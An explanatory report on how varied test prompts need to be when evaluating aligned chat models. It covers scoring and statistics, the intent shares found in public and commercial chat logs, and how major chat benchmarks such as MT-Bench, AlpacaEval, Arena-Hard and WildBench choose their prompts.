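# How varied prompts need to be when testing aligned language models: writing style, user intent and task form

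## What a chat evaluation measures and how prompts can differ

An aligned language model is one that developers have trained further, after its initial training on large amounts of text, to follow instructions and behave as they and its users want. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. To find out how good such a model is, or whether a new training method is an improvement, researchers usually give it a fixed list of requests, or prompts, and score its answers. The list is chosen by people and is short compared with what users type into a chatbot in a single day. The conclusions researchers can draw from the score depend on how the prompts vary in wording, user intent and kind of task. They also depend on how the answers are scored, a separate matter that discussions of benchmarks often confuse with the choice of prompts.

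### Fine-tuning

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to continue text. A pretrained model writes fluently, but *LLM-jp* (2024), an account of a Japanese project to build open models, points out that the model's continuation is not necessarily the response a person would expect. Given the line "How do I dispute a phone bill?", it might continue with four more questions like those on a help page. Fine-tuning is the further training that changes this behavior, and a fine-tuning method is a particular procedure for it.

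In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers itself, each answer earns a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely; often a second model, which has learned from human comparisons, supplies the reward. Preference optimization works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which one carries the mark "better". Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which, as *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) explains, replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single supervised objective. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives the loss for one pair as

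$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. The model in training gives an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $r(y)$ is positive when the model in training assigns $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the better answer, relative to the reference model, by more than that of the worse one. The formula uses only prompts from the training set, so any change in the model's behavior on other prompts is a side effect that has to be tested for.

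### From prompts to a score

*DICE* (Shrivastava, 2025) adopts a definition of a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community shares for comparing methods. The dataset of a chat benchmark is a set of open-ended user prompts. An evaluation suite is all the benchmarks on which somebody tests a model or method.

The evaluator sends each prompt to the model, stores the answer and then has to turn the answer into a number. Where a prompt has one right answer, a program can check for it, and the average over all prompts is the accuracy. A letter to a phone company has no single right answer. For such prompts the evaluator asks people or, more cheaply, an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena all depend on people or LLM judges. When the judge compares two answers, the usual summary is the win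 rate, the share of prompts on which it prefers the model's answer to that of a reference model:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

where $w_i$ is 1 if the model wins on prompt $i$ and 0 if it loses (many benchmarks count a tie as one half). A win rate of 0.6 on 500 prompts means 300 wins. It does not tell anyone whether either letter would get the charge removed. Since every prompt has the same weight, the make-up of the list also settles what the average is about: if 400 of the 500 prompts ask for a piece of writing, the win rate is mostly a result about writing.

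Most published benchmarks still do not use LLM judges. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching against a known answer and 17.1% used an LLM judge, counting partial use in both cases. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Judging errors are a separate problem from gaps in the prompt set, and fixing one does not fix the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, ran 42 models on 233 tasks and noticed in pilot runs that their LLM judge sometimes gave credit for empty outputs or for runs that lacked a required file. They sent suspicious cases to a second judge from another model family and struck out 143 positive scores.

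### Style, intent and task

For example, a customer might cancel a phone contract in May and still be billed 84 dollars for June. The table shows the customer's request for help, varied in one respect at a time.

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | "Could you please write a letter to my phone company disputing the 84-dollar charge for June? I cancelled my contract in May." | "phone co billed me 84 for june but i cancelled in MAY. write them a letter saying its wrong" |
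| User intent | The customer wants a letter, as above. | "I cancelled my phone contract in May and got a bill for June. Do I have to pay while I dispute it?" |
| Task form | The model writes the letter in a single answer. | The model searches the customer's email for the cancellation notice, fills in the company's dispute form and reports back. |

Writing style is how a request is worded, apart from its content. It includes register, dialect, errors, length and politeness. The polite customer and the hurried one need practically the same letter, so if one of them gets a worse letter, the wording caused the difference. Shrivastava lists robustness to wording among the properties that matter in almost any use of a model, and cites earlier work in which outputs varied greatly between prompts that called for the same behavior.

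User intent is what the user wants from the exchange, such as looking up a fact, getting advice or having a text written. When the intent changes, the answer should change too. Someone who asked whether to pay needs advice, and even a well-written letter would be a poor reply. In real prompts, style and intent vary together, because people who write in a hurry may also want different things. A test that compares hurried with polite prompts therefore has to hold intent fixed to isolate the effect of style.

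Authors use the term "task modality" in two senses. One is the task form, meaning the kind of output and exchange the user asks for, such as a single answer, a rewrite of the customer's own draft, a long conversation, or tool use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes similar distinctions between choosing from given options and writing freely, and between one turn and several. The other sense is the input medium, such as typed text, speech, or a photograph of the customer's bill. In this report, the term covers both.

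Liu and colleagues combine the two senses, sorting their tasks into six cells by medium (text only, or text with other inputs such as images) and form (single-step, multi-step, or multi-step with tools). Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on single-step text tasks, 99.2 out of 100, but scored 65.0 on text tasks with tools, where GPT-6.1-Sol led with 71.3. GPT-6 Astra had the best average over all tasks with images or other media, but scored only 70.0 on the single-step ones, where GPT-5.5 came first with 90.0.

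Nearly all the scores in that last cell are multiples of five, which suggests that it contains about twenty tasks, so a gap of twenty points may reflect a difference on four of them. Liu and colleagues also assigned each of their 22 source benchmarks as a whole to one cell. The tasks with tools therefore differ from the single-step tasks in subject and difficulty as well as in form, so the drop from 99.2 to 65.0 is not due to form alone.

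### Test prompts, training prompts and outputs

Papers can mean different things by "diversity". *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 269 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Of these, 188 quantified diversity, using about 80 measures under more than 100 names, and they applied these measures variously to datasets, systems and model outputs. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) first recommends that authors define what they mean by data diversity in their study.

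In a chat evaluation, one has to distinguish the variety of the test prompts from that of the training prompts and the answers. *LIMA* (2023), an influential experiment in fine-tuning on little data, used 1,000 training prompts that the researchers chose to be diverse, with answers that they deliberately kept similar in style. They collected a separate set of 300 test prompts, so the variety of the training prompts doesn't show how varied the test prompts were.

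In *Mind the Gap* (2025), researchers varied only the training data. They rewrote its user messages to be terse, informal and plain in vocabulary, fine-tuned a small model on them, and tested how well it recognized users' intent in real conversations. Accuracy fell by 2.6%, even though the terse style resembled the way people write to chatbots. The researchers attribute the drop to the narrow range of styles in training. This is a reason to vary training data, but it doesn't establish how varied a test must be.

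*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) measures how varied models' outputs are in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. It borrows a distinction between across-input diversity, which is the variety among answers to different prompts, and per-input diversity, which is the variety among repeated answers to one prompt. If a hundred customers with different complaints all receive much the same letter, across-input diversity is low. Earlier work had found that preference optimization makes outputs much less varied than supervised fine-tuning does. Guo and colleagues got a different result and think the likely reason is that the tasks differed. If they are right, findings about output diversity depend on which prompts the researchers used.

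Estève and colleagues borrow three measures of diversity from other sciences that work well for test prompts. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the prompts are spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. A suite of 490 typed letter requests and ten photographed bills has two categories and is badly unbalanced. But even a suite that scores well on all three may bear little resemblance to what customers ask.

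### Three claims from one score

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with a new method and the model wins on 60% of 500 prompts. The developer may conclude that the model did well on these prompts, that it will do well on similar requests, or that the method works in general. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. In the paper's example, a system's success on Mathematical Olympiad problems is fair evidence that it can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

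To claim that the model did well on these 500 prompts, an evaluator needs sound scoring and some assurance that the result is not a fluke of sampling. A model usually picks its words with some randomness, so a second run gives different answers.

To predict success on similar requests, one must also assume that the prompts are a fair sample of the target population, that is, of the real or intended requests to which the result is meant to apply. NIST's *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, on the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, on the wider universe of similar questions. The two have different margins of error. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance in scores between prompts, $\sigma^2$ the average variance between repeated runs on one prompt, and $m$ the number of runs per prompt. The squared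 standard errors are then

$$SE^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}, \qquad SE^2_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}$$

Suppose two thirds of the variance in the example with a win rate of 0.6 on 500 prompts lies between prompts. If the evaluator runs every prompt ten times instead of once, the standard error for the fixed list falls from 1.3 percentage points to 0.4, but the standard error for the wider population of prompts falls only from 2.2 to 1.8. This is why, as NIST notes, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

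The formula still assumes that the population consists of questions like those on the list. Benchmark builders often do little to ensure this. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks took their items only from datasets that were conveniently available, and only 17.1% used random sampling at least in part. They give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so scores on these questions do not predict performance on larger numbers.

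Coverage puts a figure on the gap. It is the share of the target population whose kinds of request appear in the evaluation suite:

$$C = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{suite}} p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of requests that belong to kind $k$. Say that half of a phone company's customers want a letter, 30% ask whether they must pay, and 20% send a photograph of the bill. A suite of typed letter requests has a coverage of 0.5. A thousand more letter requests would shrink the standard error and leave coverage where it was, while fifty photographs would lift it to 0.7. The figure depends on how finely one divides the kinds, and it falls if hurried and polite requests count separately and the suite has only polite ones. It also says nothing about how well the model does on each kind. For that the evaluator has to score each slice, meaning each subset of prompts that share a property, by itself.

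A claim about the method is broader still, because other people will apply the method to other models and data. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, distinguish a trained system, which will not change, from the method that produced it. To judge a method, they advise training several systems with different random seeds and, for general conclusions, different training data. A researcher who cannot do this should limit the claim to a gain under one particular training set.

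The training seed alone can change a model's score substantially. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training runs of the same method that differed only in the seed scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of mathematics problems. Repeated sampling from one finished model typically moved scores on the large test sets by about 0.006, so testing one model many times would have given a very precise score without showing how much the method's results vary between training runs. Results also depend on the training data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports different results for DPO with each of five preference datasets, of which TuluDPO was best on average for both base models.

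Li finds that model size and the choice of test also affect how methods compare. Among the same five methods, SimPO came last on grade-school mathematics problems with a model of 1.5 billion parameters and first with a model of 7 billion. At the smaller size, the best and worst methods were 19.3 percentage points apart on those problems, which were also the source of the training data. The gap shrank to 0.54 points on harder mathematics and 0.47 on general reasoning tests. Li's tests are not chat and the models are small, so effects of this size may not recur with chat models. But the results show that a large advantage on one kind of prompt can nearly disappear on another.

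A paper's section on "generalization" may not cover variation in test prompts. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tests whether its method, MixDPO, generalizes by applying it to another base model and another preference dataset. Both changes are on the training side, so a method can pass both checks even if every test prompt is a typed, polite request for a single-letter answer.

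## What people ask chatbots to do

A test suite of typed, polite requests for letters is narrow only if people also ask chatbots for other things. Researchers usually estimate the shares $p_k$ in the coverage formula by sorting stored conversations between users and chatbots, called logs, into categories of intent and counting them. The results vary widely. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAgentBench*, recorded the computer use of a group of mostly students, and only 6.94% of the events that involved a language model were for generating content. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found content generation in 77.4% of conversations in WildChat, a widely used public log. Both figures may be right, since the two studies covered different people, counted different things and defined their categories differently.

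### Where the logs come from

Much of this research uses four public collections. One of them, WildChat, comes from a chatbot on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Users could talk to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for free if they agreed to the publication of their conversations. The WildChat-1M release covers April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat-4.8M continues to July 2025, and its public version has about 3.2 million conversations.

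LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. They came from roughly 210,000 visitors to a demonstration of Vicuna, an early open chat model, and to Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users published through a browser extension. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *SHARECHAT* by searching the Internet Archive for links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had created to share conversations publicly. They retrieved 142,808 conversations.

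Companies have their own logs but often publish only totals. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had access to 2024 conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified prompts to M365 Copilot Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's office software, in an environment where no researcher could read the raw text. Tang and colleagues used screenshots instead of chatbot logs. Their volunteers ran software that took a screenshot every second, and a model that processes both images and text identified the moments when the volunteers were using a language model.

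### Sorting conversations by intent

An intent taxonomy is a list of categories with a definition for each. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) wrote the one in *WILDSEEK* by hand. Two of them read samples from four collections and settled on five categories: information seeking, content creation, coding, no request, and not English. They kept the list short so it would fit all four collections and annotators could apply it reliably.

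Counts and colleagues had a language model derive categories from WildChat, then merged these with categories from Microsoft's product managers to make the result fit office work. Suh and Chang adopted the taxonomy of the AI Observatory, a project by Longpre and colleagues (2026) that compares descriptions of AI use across collections of conversations. This taxonomy has nine categories for what the user is trying to do, nine for the topic and four for how a follow-up message relates to the earlier task.

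Researchers usually have a language model label the conversations, because there are millions of them, too many for people to read. Hicke and Tomlinson gave GPT-4o-mini the definitions of nine intents and asked it to explain the user's intent in one sentence and then choose one label for the whole conversation. It saw only the beginning and end of very long messages. Counts and colleagues picked one prompt at random from each conversation and showed the model three others as context, because a prompt like "give me 10 more" is unclear by itself. Ceron and colleagues labeled queries by hand, trained a smaller model on them and ran it on more than 1.8 million prompts.

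The choice of categories affects what one can learn from the results. Suppose the phone customer pastes in a draft of the complaint and asks for a better version. Hicke and Tomlinson would count this as text generation, the same as writing the letter from scratch. Counts and colleagues put it in a separate category, content refinement, and found that editing text made up almost a quarter of all use in their sample. If they had used Hicke and Tomlinson's categories, nobody could tell from the results whether a test of M365 Copilot needs mostly requests to write or mostly requests to rewrite.

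### How reliable the labels are

To check a labeling model, researchers have people label the same conversations and compare. People sometimes agree by luck, above all when one label is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

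Hicke and Tomlinson also each labeled a sample of WildChat conversations by whether the chatbot had completed, partially completed or not completed the user's task. They agreed on 157 (62%) of the 254 conversations that both labeled. One researcher marked 211 as completed and the other 138, so they would have agreed on about 49% by chance, and kappa was only 0.25. In 51 of the 97 disagreements, one chose "completed" and the other "not completed". Most of these conversations had no concrete task. For example, the user typed "Hi" and the chatbot asked how it could help.

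GPT-4o-mini did no better, agreeing with one researcher on 52% of the sample and with the other on 39%. These figures understate agreement across the full log, because the researchers sampled equally from the model's three labels, although the model had labeled most conversations as completed. They estimate agreement of 72% and 81% when the labels are weighted by their share of the full log. They now treat the completion label mainly as a sign of whether the user had a concrete task.

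Intent is easier to label than completion. Hicke and Tomlinson, who used a different model, cite an earlier check of similar instructions in which GPT-4's labels agreed with the human consensus at a kappa of 0.57 for intent and 0.70 for subject area. Yan and colleagues had 100 English messages from ShareChat sorted into 24 categories by two people, who agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.701. The labeling model matched the pair's final agreed answers on 82.0% of the messages. Nobody checked the labels in other languages, although English accounts for only 61.8% of ShareChat.

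Kappa can be low even when the labels are good. In another check, three annotators judged whether a model had correctly extracted users' intentions from ShareChat conversations. All three gave the same verdict in 85.83% of cases, yet kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.21 to 0.53. Nearly all the intentions were correct, so chance agreement was very high, which lowers kappa.

Labeling errors distort small shares more than large ones. Suppose a model recognizes 82% of the messages that belong to a category and wrongly includes 2% of the rest. If the true share is 30%, the measured share is 26%. If the true share is 1%, the measured share is 2.8%, almost three times the true value. Published figures for rare intents, such as role-play or translation in some logs, are therefore less reliable than those for common ones.

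### What the counts show

Suh and Chang allowed several labels per conversation, and their table gives the percentage of conversations that contain each function at least once. It covers only English conversations held out from training that the labeling model could classify with enough confidence.

| Function | WildChat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content generation | 77.4 | 57.3 | 79.5 |
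| Information analysis | 35.0 | 33.2 | 53.2 |
| Information retrieval | 33.5 | 42.0 | 57.8 |
| Advice and recommendations | 29.0 | 28.9 | 57.4 |
| Editing and formatting | 24.6 | 17.2 | 38.2 |
| No clear task | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| Reasoning | 8.6 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Translation | 4.7 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Role-play | 3.0 | 9.3 | 7.6 |

The columns add up to about 227, 212 and 326, so ShareGPT conversations average more than three labels and the others just over two. This is probably because ShareGPT conversations are longer. Yan and colleagues count an average of 3.51 turns in ShareGPT and 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. So the higher ShareGPT figures do not show that its users care more about every kind of task. As a share of all labels, content generation is 34% in WildChat, 27% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 24% in ShareGPT, which moves ShareGPT from first place to last. A benchmark of single prompts should correct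 for this before copying the table's proportions.

About one conversation in ten contains a request with no clear task. A test made up entirely of well-formed requests leaves these out.

The other groups gave each item a single label, but the items differ.

| Source | What the percentages refer to | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and colleagues | 175,274 prompts to M365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026, one per conversation | Information inquiry and content refinement together almost 60%; informal exchange and entertainment just over 2% |
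| Hicke and Tomlinson | 175,061 Bing Copilot conversations, April to September 2024 | Information lookup fell from 62.4% to 49.2%; text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | 7,222 events involving a language model, out of 28,528 recorded events | Information retrieval 35.1%, knowledge questions 20.4%, data analysis 9.2%, programming 8.7%, content generation 6.9% |
| Yan and colleagues | User messages in ShareChat, by platform | Seeking information: Perplexity 63.3%, Grok 42.8%, Gemini 38.3%, ChatGPT 34.2% |
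| Ceron and colleagues | Individual queries in four collections | Information seeking: 42% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 74% in prompts donated by surveyed users; content creation: 56% in WildChat |

Tang and colleagues start a new event whenever the user switches to another application, so a student who moves back and forth between a chatbot and an essay may produce several events from one conversation. Yan and colleagues report an average information-seeking share of 39.6% across the five platforms, but ChatGPT accounts for 82% of the turns in ShareChat, and weighting the platforms by turns would lower the average to about 36%.

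### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from studies defining their categories differently. Suh and Chang found information retrieval in 42.0% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, and Ceron and colleagues classified 42% of its queries as information seeking. The figures match only by coincidence, because Ceron and colleagues count requests for advice as information seeking, while the AI Observatory puts them in a separate category. The percentages are also of different things, conversations and queries.

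But different taxonomies cannot fully explain the differences. Ceron and colleagues applied the same five categories to all four of their collections, and information seeking was the largest category in three of them, while content creation dominated WildChat. The people who donated prompts were chosen to represent different socioeconomic groups, and each gave up to ten, so heavy users could not dominate the collection. However, the donors may have picked prompts they were happy to show to researchers.

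WildChat's users seem to be unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson compared them with Bing Copilot users by measuring the distance between distributions, where 0 means identical. The distance in intents was 0.34 from people who used Copilot on at most ten days and 0.26 from those who used it on 26 days or more. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of use on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, while programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. A free chatbot on a site for developers probably attracts people who already know what they want from a language model. This matters for evaluation because the tasks in WildBench, a chat benchmark, also come from WildChat.

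In the full WildChat-4.8M release, 39% of conversations open with a template, which Hicke and Tomlinson define as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations. Many of these requests look like the output of programs rather than people chatting. The most common template appears 200,698 times and sets up a playful character for a chat group of the game Blockman Go. Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything after August 2024, when templates became especially frequent, and Suh and Chang filtered out common openings. A developer whose customers send requests from their own software might want to keep the templated requests.

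Users who choose to share a conversation probably pick one that is useful or presentable. Suh and Chang found adult or illicit content in 10.4% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations but in only 1.8% of the shared conversations in ShareGPT. Users' choices may not explain all of this difference, because the people who prepared ShareGPT also removed inappropriate examples.

People also use different products for different things. Perplexity presents itself as a search tool, and its users in ShareChat mostly seek information. Counts and colleagues estimate that 82% to 89% of M365 Copilot Chat use is for work, and they cite 27% for ChatGPT from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025). They also matched their categories by hand to that study's. Writing was the most common category in both M365 Copilot and work-related ChatGPT use, while technical help was 14% for Copilot and 10% for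 ChatGPT. The matching may explain some of that gap, because it counts analyzing Excel data as technical help. The M365 Copilot figures also leave out what people do directly in Word or Outlook, such as pressing a button to summarize an email thread, so they understate how often office workers ask for summaries.

What people ask for differs greatly by occupation, even within one product. Programming accounts for 20% of M365 Copilot Chat prompts from people in software and IT, but rounds to 0% among people in real estate, whose prompts are 38% content refinement.

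Finally, usage changes over time. In M365 Copilot Chat, information inquiry fell from 38% to 33% of prompts between June and September 2025, while content refinement rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users over time and found that individuals changed little, and that the larger changes in the overall figures came from new users with different habits. An old log can therefore become a poor guide to current use even if the people in it still behave as they did.

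### What intent shares leave out

A benchmark builder could take prompts from any of these collections and adjust the proportions if intent were the only important difference between them. To test how much else differs, Suh and Chang trained a classifier to tell which of seven collections an English conversation came from: the two WildChat releases, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a newer Chatbot Arena set, ShareChat, ShareGPT, and conversations by crowdworkers paid by Anthropic. They gave the classifier only the user's side of each conversation and removed giveaways such as the tags that replace people's names in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

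The classifier was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It was least accurate at telling the two WildChat releases apart, which it did in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. It distinguished ShareGPT from the crowdworkers' conversations in 97.1% of cases.

The researchers then compared WildChat-1M, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT in pairs, using subsets with the same totals for function, topic, type of follow-up, number of turns and length. The classifier still identified the right source in 74.9% to 83.2% of cases, a drop of 3.0 to 6.0 percentage points. Most of what distinguishes the collections therefore remains when their intent shares are equal.

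It isn't clear what the remaining difference consists of. In a test with three collections, the classifier reached 72.5% with all of a user's messages and 68.8% with the opening message alone, so most of the information is in the first request. Putting all the text in lower case lowered the score by only 0.6 points. The rest could be wording, or intent at a finer level than the taxonomy records, since content generation, for example, includes both complaint letters and poems. Combinations can also differ when the totals match. Two subsets with equal shares of advice and of health topics can contain very different amounts of health advice.

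These differences can affect a comparison between models. Suh and Chang fine-tuned a language model on each collection to simulate a user, then had the simulated users bring the same 100 grade-school math problems to two chatbots over several short messages. With the simulated user trained on WildChat-1M, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solved 9.6% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 10.0%. With the one trained on ShareGPT, the scores were 24.8% and 14.4%. An evaluator would have judged the chatbots equal using the first simulated user, but Qwen clearly better using the second. The size of the effect may not carry over to current products, because both chatbots are small and old by 2026 standards and the users were simulated.

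### Choosing a target population

Whether a test suite is narrow depends on whose requests it is supposed to cover. Suppose a suite has only writing tasks, like the letters to the phone company. Under the categories of Ceron and colleagues, it would cover at most 56% of WildChat queries, but at most 26% of the prompts from surveyed users, because 74% of those seek information.

Anyone who calls prompts "representative" therefore needs to state which population they represent. Yan and colleagues say that neither WildChat nor ShareChat is a ground truth, and Suh and Chang point out that their results do not identify one representative collection. A usable description of a target population covers the product, the users, the period, the languages and what counts as one case. If every conversation has the same weight, people who use a chatbot daily influence the result far more than people who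 use it once a month. Giving every user the same weight better captures a typical user's experience but provides less information about the bulk of the traffic. A phone company testing a chatbot for billing complaints would choose its own customers as the population, and general usage figures would help it little.

Logs of ordinary commercial use are mostly private, which limits what outside researchers can test. Microsoft's studies report how common each intent is in Bing Copilot and M365 Copilot, but they provide no prompts for a public test. Researchers can sample WildChat prompts in proportions that match M365 Copilot, but Suh and Chang's matching experiment suggests that those prompts would probably still differ from what office workers type. A developer can sample from its own logs, with users' consent. Others can at least repeat a test with prompts from a second collection and see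 whether the result holds.

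## How the main chat benchmarks choose their prompts

Most companies keep their chat logs private, so the designers of public benchmarks have had to find prompts elsewhere. They have written questions, combined older test sets, drawn on public logs, or asked users to share past conversations. The best-known of these benchmarks are MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, which all date from 2023 or 2024. The models first tested on them are long out of date, but researchers continued to use the prompts to compare fine-tuning methods.

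### Questions written for testing

MT-Bench consists of 80 English questions, which its designers wrote by hand for eight categories of task. Each question has a follow-up that builds on the model's first answer, so a model answers 160 prompts in all. For example, the first prompt might ask for a letter disputing the 84-dollar phone charge and the second for a version half as long, so each model would shorten its own letter. Lin, Deng and colleagues, in *WildBench* (2024), consider 80 examples too few for a comprehensive evaluation. If the eight categories are equally large, each has ten questions, and a single bad answer affects a tenth of the category's result. The designers also chose the categories in advance, so the mix reflects their view of what a model should be able to do and is weak evidence of how often users ask for each kind of task.

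AlpacaEval took its 805 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of tools for testing fine-tuning methods cheaply. Dubois, Li and colleagues, in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), wanted prompts that resemble real use. They had some from visitors to a public demonstration of the Alpaca model but, for privacy reasons, did not publish them. They used them as a guide for combining five public test sets: 252 prompts from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. They found that they needed several sets to match the results on the demonstration prompts.

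The five sets contain quite different requests. In a copy of AlpacaEval on Hugging Face that gives the origin of each prompt, Anthropic's set includes a question about finding water in the desert, Vicuna's a request to describe daily life as a colonist on Mars, and Open Assistant's a request for a sorting algorithm in Lean 4, a language for formal proofs. The overall mix is still lopsided. Lin and colleagues classify more than half of the prompts as information seeking, 6% as coding and 3% as mathematics, and they found over 20 that test whether a model can write recipes. The same paper also describes AlpacaEval as mainly simple instructions such as rewriting tasks. That is hard to reconcile with these percentages, so they are best read as rough.

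On the *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI, a site for Python software, the benchmark's designers warn that its prompts may not represent advanced uses of language models, and they advise against relying on it to decide whether to release a model.

AlpacaEval 2.0 kept the prompts of the first version but changed the scoring. In the first version, the judge compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 won 95.3% of these comparisons, which left little room for better models to score higher. Version 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model and by default corrects the win rate for answer length, because LLM judges tend to favor long answers. A model's win rates in the two versions can therefore be very different even if it answers the same 805 prompts equally well.

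### Prompts selected from logs

The designers of Arena-Hard wanted prompts from real users without having to read hundreds of thousands of them. Their source was Chatbot Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe an automatic procedure with five steps:

1. They took 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn, and everything that was not in English.
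2. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar prompts into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt against seven criteria and gave it a point for each one it met. The criteria are specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
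4. They discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five, which left more than 500 topics.
5. They chose 250 of these topics at random and took two prompts from each.

Applying the procedure to 200,000 prompts cost about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo and would have cost about $45 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model. The low cost matters because the designers wanted to repeat the selection whenever the old prompts became too easy or leaked into training data.

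*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), an earlier description by LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, gives the topic cut-off as six instead of five, which would be far stricter. In a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts labeled by GPT-3.5-Turbo, only 0.2% met all seven criteria, so a topic could average six only if nearly all its prompts scored six. Anyone rebuilding the benchmark from the published description needs to know which figure is right.

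To check GPT-4-Turbo's labels, Li and colleagues compared them with the majority vote of three other models on 200 prompts and found 85.6% agreement. This shows that the models apply the criteria similarly, but people might apply them differently. LMSYS acknowledges that the models may have biased the selection.

The last step also affects the mix, because each sampled topic contributes two prompts, however many people asked about it. A subject that the algorithm splits into many small topics therefore gets more prompts than one it leaves whole. Lin and colleagues classify more than 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging.

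WildBench has 1,024 tasks from WildChat, the log of free ChatGPT conversations described earlier. Lin and colleagues removed requests shorter than 10 tokens (words or parts of words) or longer than 3,000. They also removed conversations that were toxic, not in English, or longer than five turns. They kept only one request from each group of close matches. They then kept only the last conversation from each device, which prevents a few heavy users from dominating the list.

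Next, three models rated the difficulty of each task on a five-point scale, and Lin and colleagues dropped the tasks that all three rated easy or very easy. From the rest, they randomly sampled 1,500, keeping the shares of the task categories close to those in WildChat. GPT-4-Turbo summarized what each user wanted, and human reviewers used the summaries to remove requests that made no sense. This step removed about a third of the 1,500 tasks.

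WildBench gives the model the earlier part of a conversation, up to four turns, and asks for the next answer. The earlier answers come from GPT-4, whereas in MT-Bench the model continues from its own. Lin and colleagues had little choice but to keep GPT-4's answers, because nobody can know what the user would have written after different ones. The final request alone is on average about six times as long as a prompt in AlpacaEval and more than twice as long as one in Arena-Hard.

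Because the shares follow WildChat, WildBench also inherits the unusual habits of WildChat's users, which Lin and colleagues list among their limitations.

### Cases that users reported

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) collected the prompts for *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* directly from chatbot users. In February 2024 they recruited 712 participants from 23 countries through Prolific, a paid survey site, and through X and WeChat. They asked each participant to submit five to ten real conversations with any chatbot and say what they had wanted from each. The resulting benchmark, User Reported Scenarios (URS), has 1,846 cases from 15 chatbots.

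That is about 2.6 cases per participant, so either many people submitted fewer than five or the cleaning removed a large share of their cases. Wang and colleagues removed badly formatted cases and repeated requests by the same person, kept only the first valid question of each conversation, and had outside reviewers discard low-quality cases.

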